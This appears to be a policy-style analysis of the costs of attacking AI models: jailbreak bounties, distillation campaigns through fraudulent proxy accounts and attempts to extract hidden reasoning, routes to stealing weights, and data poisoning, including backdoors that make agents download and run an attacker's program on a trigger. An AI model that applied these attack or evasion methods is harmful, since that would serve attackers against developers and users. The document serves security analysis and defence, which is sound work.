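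Fear of harm explains the biology rewards better, since a single successful attack could be catastrophic even if nobody profits. Publicity seems to have more influence on which programmes exist and who may join them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Anthropic opened its cyber programme to everyone after the US government forced Fable 5 offline, but kept its biology programme closed. They attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk.

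A developer also has little reason to pay much for an attack that is easy to find. Prizes in the 2025 Gray Swan contest averaged less than $3 per successful attack. Agents have since become harder to hijack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test using 1,810 attacks collected from Gray Swan's 2026 contests. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker would succeed about 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

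The larger prize fund in October 2026 may reflect a shortage of testers as much as the value of the targets. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill to set up than fooling a chatbot. In the company's first contest, in September 2024, participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne.

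Developers can also search for flaws themselves. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours. At $1 an hour, that would cost $200,000, four times the biology reward. The estimate excludes the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks, which it then tried to block, but its attackers had access to the model's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. A bounty is only a small part of what a developer spends on finding jailbreaks, so its size is a poor measure of how much the developer thinks finding them is worth.

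### Software exploits sell for much more

Some companies buy undisclosed software flaws and resell them, mainly to governments. In 2024 one such broker, Crowdfense, advertised $5 million to $7 million for a way to take over an iPhone without its owner tapping anything. Sellers may have received a different amount, but the advertised offer is at least 100 times OpenAI's biology reward.

An exploit can stay useful for years. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about. They estimated that an exploit and its flaw last an average of 6.9 years before the flaw becomes public. A quarter last less than about 1.5 years, and a quarter last more than 9.5 years. Outsiders discover and disclose only about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile in a year.

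An attack worth $1 million a year to its buyer would bring in $6.9 million over 6.9 years, ignoring discounting. A jailbreak with the same annual value that the developer closes after two weeks would bring in about $38,000. The gap may be smaller today. AI has probably shortened the life of software flaws since 2017, because models can now find flaws that people overlooked for decades.

The difference in lifespan comes partly from who controls the software. A phone maker has to learn about a flaw, write a fix and wait for millions of owners to install it. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers or through a few cloud companies, so it can change the filters for everybody at once. It can also see how a jailbreak is being used. Anthropic keeps all business traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to look for new jailbreaks. The more a buyer uses a jailbreak,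 the easier it is for the developer to find and block it.

Jailbreaks are also hard to verify before purchase. The seller of an iPhone exploit can demonstrate it on a phone the buyer supplies. Screenshots of a jailbreak are easy to fake, and letting the buyer try the prompt gives away the product. Even real output may be useless. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined a researcher's supposed Fable 5 jailbreak and concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5. The company said the rest contained only general information already available to the public. A buyer on a criminal forum couldn't check Anthropic's records to verify where the outputs came from.

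### Who buys jailbreaks

There is good evidence that people sell access to jailbroken models, as the Xanthorox service did. Selling access avoids the verification problem, because customers can try the service and stop paying when it fails, without the seller having to reveal the prompt.

There is little evidence of a market in jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that researchers without a well-paid legal channel might turn to the black market, but the warning doesn't show that such sales happen. They also cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, trains its members to jailbreak models, which suggests that some attackers make their own jailbreaks. Private sales would leave few public traces, so the lack of published prices is only weak evidence that nobody is buying.

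One open buyer is 0DIN, a bounty programme that Mozilla launched in 2024 to collect flaws in other companies' AI models, with advertised rewards of up to $15,000. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already in 0DIN's collection worked on Fable 5 on the model's first day. From the same collection, 91 worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. These are 0DIN's own counts, and they may include jailbreaks that are not universal. Still, new jailbreaks should fetch the highest prices for models on which few old ones work.

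### Researchers who stay away

An unclaimed reward is informative only if skilled people tried to claim it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave give several reasons why many don't try. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. Both therefore know the reporting system from the researcher's side and would benefit from a better one.

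Barton-Cooper and Gleave first complain that researchers often have nowhere to send a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, so users should report them through the product itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found a thumbs-down button and a legal complaint form, neither of which lets a researcher explain how a jailbreak works. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

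Anthropic and OpenAI pay for biology jailbreaks, but only from people they have accepted, who must sign NDAs. Anthropic's terms bar participants from discussing jailbreaks without its permission, even after it has fixed them. It is unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. The developers grade the submissions themselves, using unpublished criteria. A researcher outside these programmes may be breaking the terms of service just by testing.

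Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer can block it would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and propose narrower NDAs that would keep prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work after a fix. They also want published grading criteria and, later, an independent organisation to receive reports and pass them to every affected developer. Software companies have had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988.

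These problems distort bounty evidence in both directions. When skilled researchers refuse to sign the NDA, a reward can go unclaimed even though they could find a jailbreak cheaply, and the model looks safer than it is. When someone wins but the NDA hides it, outsiders never learn that the cost was below the reward. If a researcher posts a jailbreak on social media instead, outsiders see no price. A developer that rejects a valid submission can advertise the reward as unclaimed, which gives it a reason to grade strictly.

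### From an unclaimed reward to a bound on cost

Suppose a developer offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, announces after six months that nobody has claimed it, and is telling the truth. Let *R* be the reward, *w* the chance that a person who finds a jailbreak gets paid, *B* the value of any other benefit such as reputation, and *T* what the person would pay to avoid the programme's terms. Someone capable of finding a jailbreak would stay away if its cost, *C*, were high enough that

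*C* > *w* × *R* + *B* − *T*

If the chance of payment is 60%, the reputation is worth $5,000 and signing the NDA feels like a $10,000 loss, the bound is $30,000 + $5,000 − $10,000 = $25,000, half the advertised reward. If competition and strict grading reduce the chance of payment to 20%, the bound drops to $5,000.

This calculation assumes that at least one capable person knew about the programme, could join, had time and estimated the cost correctly. If all the capable people were busy with better-paid jobs, the reward would have gone unclaimed almost regardless of what the attack cost, so there would be no bound. The bound also applies to the most suitable participant's cost, and an attacker with better tools or more experience could spend less.

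The number of hours gives a second estimate that does not depend on the reward. If jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant rate and the average search takes 333 hours, the chance of 1,000 hours without a success is about 5%. For the Fable 5 bounty, this suggests with 95% confidence that a universal cyber jailbreak would take participants more than 333 hours on average, or about $67,000 at $200 an hour. That is nearly five times FAR.AI's minimum of about $14,000 for the same model, which covers only request fees.

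But the testers who put in the 1,000 hours varied widely in skill. If only 100 of those hours came from testers as skilled as the attacker, the bound falls to 33 hours and about $6,700. AISI's specialists needed only hours or days for the partial jailbreaks of Fable 5 described earlier, though SC Media reported that they had not got the model to complete a long attack. AISI cautioned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testers had a short window and were adapting their methods to a new kind of task.

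An attacker may also need much less than a universal jailbreak. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, spent five days getting Opus 4.8, protected by an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. For one person working eight hours a day at $200 an hour, that is $8,000 of labour. The $67,000 figure would not apply to a criminal who needed only that exploit.

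## Copying a model through its interface and stealing its weights

A rival developer usually wants a model's abilities in its own system. It can either distil the model through customer accounts or steal the weights, which requires a break-in or an insider's help.

| | Distillation | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Customer accounts, often under false names | An intrusion into the developer's systems, or an insider |
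| Cost | Thousands of dollars to perhaps $20 million in fees, plus the cost of training | Up to $10 million for a standard state operation on RAND's scale, and far more for a top priority |
| Risk of detection | High, because every request passes through the developer's servers | Hard to estimate, though moving such a large file may attract attention |
| What the attacker gets | Some of the abilities, in a model the attacker has to train | The complete model, ready to run on suitable hardware |
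| How the prize ages | The attacker can switch to each new release | The copy stays at the stolen version |

Distillation lowers the target value of a model's weights because a rival can use it instead of theft. Suppose the complete model would save a rival $200 million, while a $10 million distillation campaign would bring benefits worth $60 million. Distillation would then net the rival $50 million, leaving the weights with a target value of $150 million. A $10 million theft attempt with a one-in-five chance of success would be worthwhile, because its average return before expenses is $30 million. But if the rival would also pay $25 million to avoid the risk of prosecution and lost export markets, the attempt effectively costs $35 million and is no longer worthwhile. A state agency with little fear of prosecution might still attempt it.

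### The campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 per account. Claude is not sold in China, so the three developers allegedly used proxy services that resell access.

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and agents' use of tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million covered a wider range, including data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. In some of its 150,000 exchanges, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, which produces scores for training another model. In others, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, or to find uncontroversial ways of answering questions about dissidents and party leaders.

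Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check these claims because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was still running, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. MiniMax was evidently following Anthropic's releases closely and had software that could change targets quickly. All three companies also concentrated on the abilities that most distinguished Claude from its competitors, for which another model would have been least useful as a substitute.

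Distillation is a custom attack, even though it consists of millions of cheap requests, because the work of choosing tasks, writing prompts and filtering replies is done to copy a small family of models. But the access comes from businesses that serve many customers. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. A developer planning a distillation campaign can therefore rent most of what it needs to evade bans.

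### Larger campaigns since February

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train three versions of its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

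Hidden reasoning was a common target. Developers such as Anthropic and Google show users a summary of a model's reasoning, partly because the full text is valuable training material. One unnamed developer sent over 12,000 test requests to Claude, each trying a different way to extract the full text. Nearly all failed, but the developer used the few successful methods in a larger campaign.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If customers were paying for those requests, their fees would have offset part of the cost of distillation. The practice also exposed customers' data to an American company. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage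 of a particular person and thought the model was Moonshot's Kimi.

A developer can also distil a model without sending it any requests. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect such transcripts.

Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, is the clearest case of an attacker changing targets because of safeguards. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable 5. It eventually gave up and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because, Anthropic says, Zhipu's employees judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic benefits from reporting that its best-protected model resisted copying, although its account also shows that Zhipu fell back on an older Anthropic model.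 Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not generally available. Distillation takes a great many requests, so limiting access to a few customers is a strong defence against it.

Distillers have also targeted Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts designed to make the model reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign in real time and says it protected the reasoning. Google also warns that smaller businesses could be targets, for example if they sell access to a model tuned for financial analysis and a competitor wants to copy it.

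### What a campaign costs

Neither company published the attackers' expenses, but the number of exchanges allows a rough estimate:

cost = exchanges × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + accounts × price per account

Claude Opus 4.6 has a list price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If an average exchange has 2,000 tokens of each, it costs six cents. A coding agent sends more background material with each request, so the second estimate uses 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, which cost 15 cents.

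| Campaign | Exchanges | Fees at 6 cents each | Fees at 15 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February account | 150,000 | $9,000 | $23,000 |
| Moonshot, February account | 3.4 million | $204,000 | $510,000 |
| MiniMax, February account | 13 million | $780,000 | $2.0 million |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | $24,000 | $60,000 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | $9.1 million | $23 million |
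| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | $1.4 million | $3.5 million |
| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | $204,000 | $510,000 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | $730,000 | $1.8 million |

The three campaigns in the February account would have cost about $1 million to $2.5 million in fees. Buying 24,000 accounts at $30 each, the price assumed in the earlier example of account bans, would add $720,000. Bans could therefore make a campaign considerably more expensive but still affordable.

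The true figures could be several times higher or lower. Some agent sessions carry far more than 20,000 tokens of background, and some exchanges involved cheaper models. Distillers also seldom pay list price. US agencies say distillers share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and Anthropic says proxy services use stolen cards and access keys.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If a comparable training run costs $30 million, MiniMax's fees would be roughly 3% to 7% of that. The training figure excludes wages and failed experiments before a successful run, so the original developer's full cost is much higher.

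But the comparison also makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because a rival still has to build a base model, obtain chips and train on the replies. Distillation mostly saves the rival the work of finding good tasks, solving them and grading the results. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, a $2 million campaign breaks even when it saves five engineer-years of work. That seems easy for a company already training a frontier model.

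### The US government's accusations

On April 23, 2026, the White House sent federal agencies a memorandum about the campaigns. Its author, science adviser Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of using jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models. He argued that models built this way might be unreliable as developers got better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

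In the memorandum, the US government promised to share intelligence with American companies, help them coordinate and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that these steps would deter the distillers and criticised the omission of tighter chip export controls. China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander". Congress was considering harsher measures, and the day before the memorandum a House committee had advanced a bill to list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

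On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

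They recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts and share what they find with other providers. They also suggest subtly altering replies to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. This lowers the target value without changing the attack cost, but it could also give worse answers to legitimate customers who are wrongly suspected.

The advisory lists the models that each company copied, but some details are hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. R1 had come out in January. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions of V3, but the agencies don't say so. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and build on. These problems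 are a reason to be cautious about the specifics, though the general accusation agrees with what several developers have reported.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it calls the allegations baseless in fact and law, and says distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models. It also objects to the "broad geographic restrictions" in American companies' user agreements and threatens countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese developers.

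DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The three companies accused in February had also not commented publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

The complaint about double standards has some force outside China too. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's accusations beside the $1.5 billion the company paid to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books for training. American companies disagree about distillation, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), and many use Chinese open-weight models. In July, Kratsios set out a White House position that defended distillation for making smaller, more efficient models but condemned covert campaigns, according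 to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

### How much distillation explains

Kratsios made that distinction while accusing Moonshot of copying Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record.

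Xia's timeline leaves out Fable's first release, from June 9 until export controls took it offline on June 12. Including it gives Moonshot about 18 days of possible access. That is too short to train a frontier model from scratch, but it could be long enough to collect replies and use them in the last stage of training a nearly finished model. At its peak rate, Alibaba's campaign would have gathered more than 50 million exchanges in 18 days.

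That makes the accusation possible but doesn't prove it. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of published evidence, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations. The agencies later repeated the claim that Moonshot had extracted significant Fable 5 data for K3. Anthropic's September account doesn't directly support this, because it describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at Opus models and mentions only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu.

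People also disagree more broadly about whether distillation is the main reason Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. Anthropic argues that their progress depends "in significant part" on extracted abilities, and that observers who don't know this wrongly conclude that export controls have failed. Anthropic has long supported those controls, so it has both a policy and a commercial interest in this explanation. In its September account, Anthropic adds that distillation greatly improved coding, reasoning and tool use in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected. The experiments suggest the data could be useful, but they don't measure how much of it was used to train Qwen or Kimi.

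In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce attributes the country's AI progress to years of basic research. It cites the short interval between American and Chinese releases, and some Chinese models that it says already lead the world. A model can't surpass its teacher just by imitating it, so a real lead in some area would suggest that the developer had contributed something of its own. The short interval is weaker evidence, because distillation would also shorten it.

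The dispute over DeepSeek's costs is partly about what to count. DeepSeek put the training cost of V3 at $5.6 million, which excluded earlier research and experiments. The NSA, CISA and FBI call that figure misleading because it also leaves out the true cost of distilled data. At six cents an exchange, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 93 million exchanges to double the figure, and Anthropic's February count was 150,000. Exchanges with other developers' models would add to that count. But if "true cost" means what American companies spent to create the abilities, the figure could be many times larger.

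Open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months in general ability and by six to seven months in hacking. Distillation could explain the wider gap in hacking if developers guard hacking answers more closely, because distillers would have less material to copy. Chinese developers may also have put less effort into hacking or had less suitable training data. A proper test would train the same model with and without the distilled replies, and only the accused companies have the material to do that.

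Distillation probably saves a capable developer time on particular skills, but it seems unlikely to replace the rest of the work. Many companies can afford the fees, but very few have the chips, base model and staff to turn 13 million exchanges into a competitive product. Developers should therefore expect most large campaigns to come from a small group of serious rivals, who will probably return with each new release.

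### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists 38 ways to steal weights. An attacker might exploit a flaw in the developer's software, use an employee's password, tamper with a supplier's equipment or bribe somebody with access. Some routes require a physical break-in.

The study estimates how feasible each route is for the five classes of attacker introduced earlier. It then defines a security level to match each class.

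| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | States running a standard operation |
| SL5 | Leading states running a top-priority operation |

The number of routes matters because a thief needs only one to work. If an attacker can try *n* independent routes and each has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

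1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attacker tried 38 routes, each with a 2% chance of working, they would succeed 54% of the time. If the developer completely closed half of the routes, the attacker would still succeed 32% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real routes are neither independent nor equally likely to work, and a failed attempt may alert the developer. But because an attacker needs only one route to work, a developer with excellent defences against hackers may remain exposed if one contractor has too much access.

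RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. These measures can block many routes at once. Limiting outgoing traffic also helps because the weights are such a large file. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. Stealing that file would take about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but more than 18 days if the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second.

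The hardware and expertise needed to run stolen weights could take up much of a criminal gang's profit. A state or a large rival would have less difficulty, and could remove the model's refusal training, study it for weaknesses and continue training it. The stolen copy would still become outdated as the developer released newer models. If a break-in takes a year to prepare, the attacker has to aim for whatever model the developer will have by then, so the attacker is choosing a developer rather than a particular model. Someone distilling a model through its interface can switch to a new one within a day, as MiniMax did.

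### Know-how may be cheaper to steal

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's analysis to "algorithmic insights", the technical knowledge that lets a developer train better models or train them more cheaply. This includes methods, design choices and the results of failed experiments. They counted 44 ways to steal this knowledge, six more than for weights.

The extra routes make little difference by themselves. If each route had a 2% chance of success, the extra ones would raise the chance that at least one works from 54% to 59%. Each route's chance of success matters more. If the average were 4%, the chance that at least one works would be 83%, and there are good reasons to expect know-how to be easier to take.

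Weights can be kept on a few locked-down machines, since hardly anyone needs to read them. Know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, because researchers have to discuss it to do their work. Limiting outgoing traffic doesn't protect it, because a 100-page document of one megabyte would pass through a 10-megabit-per-second connection in less than a second. An employee who moves to a competitor may take useful knowledge without copying a file, and courts may have trouble separating that knowledge from ordinary professional experience.

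Know-how can also stay valuable after the model it came from is obsolete. If a method halves the computing needed for a $100 million training run, it saves a rival $50 million on the next model and may save more on later ones, until competitors discover or publish it. But it has fewer buyers, because it is worth almost nothing to a gang without a data centre, and a rival still has to pay for the other half of the run.

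### Documented thefts and leaks

The best-documented case of insider theft involved technical know-how. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets, which Axios says he shared with two Chinese companies. Prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal account over about a year while planning his own company in China. The files described Google's chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer for training AI. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

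Ding worked at Google, so he didn't need to defeat its outer defences. An outside group would have had to spend heavily to get the same documents. The personal consequences for Ding far outweighed the expense of copying the files, and a thief who expected to be caught would presumably have demanded a very large reward.

The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

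Weights have also leaked, mostly those of less protected models. In 2022, hackers took image models from NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and art tools. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and a copy was circulating publicly about a week later. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Nobody had to break into Meta or Mistral, because both had already given the weights to others. Extortionists also took a proprietary model from the healthcare organisation that Mitchell described.

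Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a leading closed model's weights, but one could have happened without being reported. A state would have strong reasons to keep a successful theft secret, and the developer might not notice it. Google said it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by tracked state groups in 2025, which is helpful but covers only what Google could observe.

Unauthorised use of a restricted model is a less serious breach than theft of its weights. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a claim that somebody had gained unauthorised access to Mythos. Such an intruder could send the model requests, and might start to distil it, but would not have its weights, and Anthropic could end the access by closing the account. A restricted model's security depends on its approved customers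 and their suppliers as well as its developer, and an attacker will probably look for the weakest of them.

### The developers' own security claims

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including limits on outgoing traffic and a requirement that two people approve access. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. It did not claim that they would protect against the most sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted Anthropic. On RAND's scale, this protection is close to SL3 for outside attackers and well short of SL5.

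Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in its safety framework to set security goals for models with particular dangerous abilities, and OpenAI's framework requires stronger protection once a model reaches a high level of capability. These commitments concern design, and none of the three companies publishes enough for an outsider to estimate *p*, the probability in the attacker's calculation that a given attacker would succeed. *p* therefore remains much less certain for weight theft than for a jailbreak.

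The US government has treated theft by states as a problem companies can't solve alone. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the defence secretary, the head of the NSA and other officials to work with "willing private-sector companies" on protecting frontier models from theft and copying, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Participation is voluntary, and because the memorandum has a classified annex, the public may not learn how well it protects the models.

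## Poisoning what a system learns from or retrieves

An attacker who plants text on the web, hoping that a developer will train on it, has to do the work first and may wait a year for the next model, whereas someone developing a jailbreak sees the model's reply within seconds. If the planted text has no apparent effect, the attacker can't tell whether the developer never collected it, a filter removed it or later training erased its effect. However, a single successful attack can affect every user of the model.

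Let *i* be the chance that the material gets in, *k* the chance that it still affects the finished system, *t* the wait in years and *r* the yearly rate at which the attacker discounts later income. The attack makes money on average when

*i* × *k* × *V* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ > *C*

Suppose an attacker spends $50,000 on text that has a 30% chance of entering the training data and, if it does, a 20% chance of having the intended effect. With a one-year wait and a discount rate of 25%, success has to be worth more than $1.04 million for the attack to be profitable. If the attacker instead spends $5,000 on web pages that an assistant will look up the same day, with a 50% chance of success, success has to be worth more than $10,000.

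The difference depends on which material the attacker poisons. Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. They then use much smaller datasets to teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Once deployed, the system may also look up documents or saved notes about the user before it answers.

| | Pretraining data | Later training data | Retrieved documents and memories |
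|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Publishing enough text that survives filtering | Getting access to the dataset, or getting a victim to install an altered model | Publishing a few pages, or getting a user to click a link |
| Usual delay | Months to over a year | Hours to months | Minutes to days |
| Precision | Low for general opinions, higher with a trigger | High | High, down to one question or one user |
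| Testing | After the model's release | Immediate on the attacker's own copy | Immediate on most public assistants |
| Reach | Every user of the model | Everyone who uses that version | People who ask a matching question, or one user |

### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, which would have made larger models harder to poison. The team came from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

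The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, except for some models in the two smaller sizes, which were trained on half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each combination of model size, data amount and poison count three times.

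The researchers tried to create a **backdoor**, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the trigger was a phrase that should make the model write gibberish. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably garbled. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

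The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required the same percentage at every model size, the largest models would have needed about 5,400 documents.

The behaviour was harmless, and even the largest of these models is small by current standards. Further training on clean text also weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic limited the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

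### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a more dangerous attack, poisoning pretraining data so that an agent would download and run an attacker's program when it met a trigger. They pretrained models of up to four billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer.

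One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear in that company's ordinary work. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of requests containing such a path and 10.5% of those containing the rare string. Larger models were more vulnerable, and poisoned models did as well on ability tests as clean ones.

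This took far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' figures imply that 0.1% was about 500,000. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. The team always used a dataset of the same size, so the results don't show whether this kind of backdoor needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed percentage. If it needs 0.1%, poisoning a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 50 million documents.

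The company-name trigger matters for predicting targets because an attacker could use it to attack one organisation through a widely used model. Poison in public data can therefore still be a custom attack.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an outsider has placed a backdoor in a leading deployed model. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since ordinary capability tests would probably miss one.

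### Getting text into the training data

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an outsider could cheaply plant data in training sets. Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the files, so anyone who buys an expired address can change what later users download. An attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, for about $60, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). Carlini and his co-authors also looked at Wikipedia, where an attacker could time edits to land just before a dataset's makers copied the site.

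In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated comments on ordinary websites and ran them through the public filters behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Only 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker choosing pages at random would need to try roughly 190,000 to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset.

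Most of the loss comes from pages without comments. On pages that have them, about 4% of planted comments would survive, so it would take around 6,300 attempts for 250 to survive. At one cent per attempt, that would cost $63, while the 500,000 documents in the agent experiment would cost about $126,000. Both estimates are probably too low, because the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, compared with 1,680 tokens for Souly's documents, and websites would block many automated posts.

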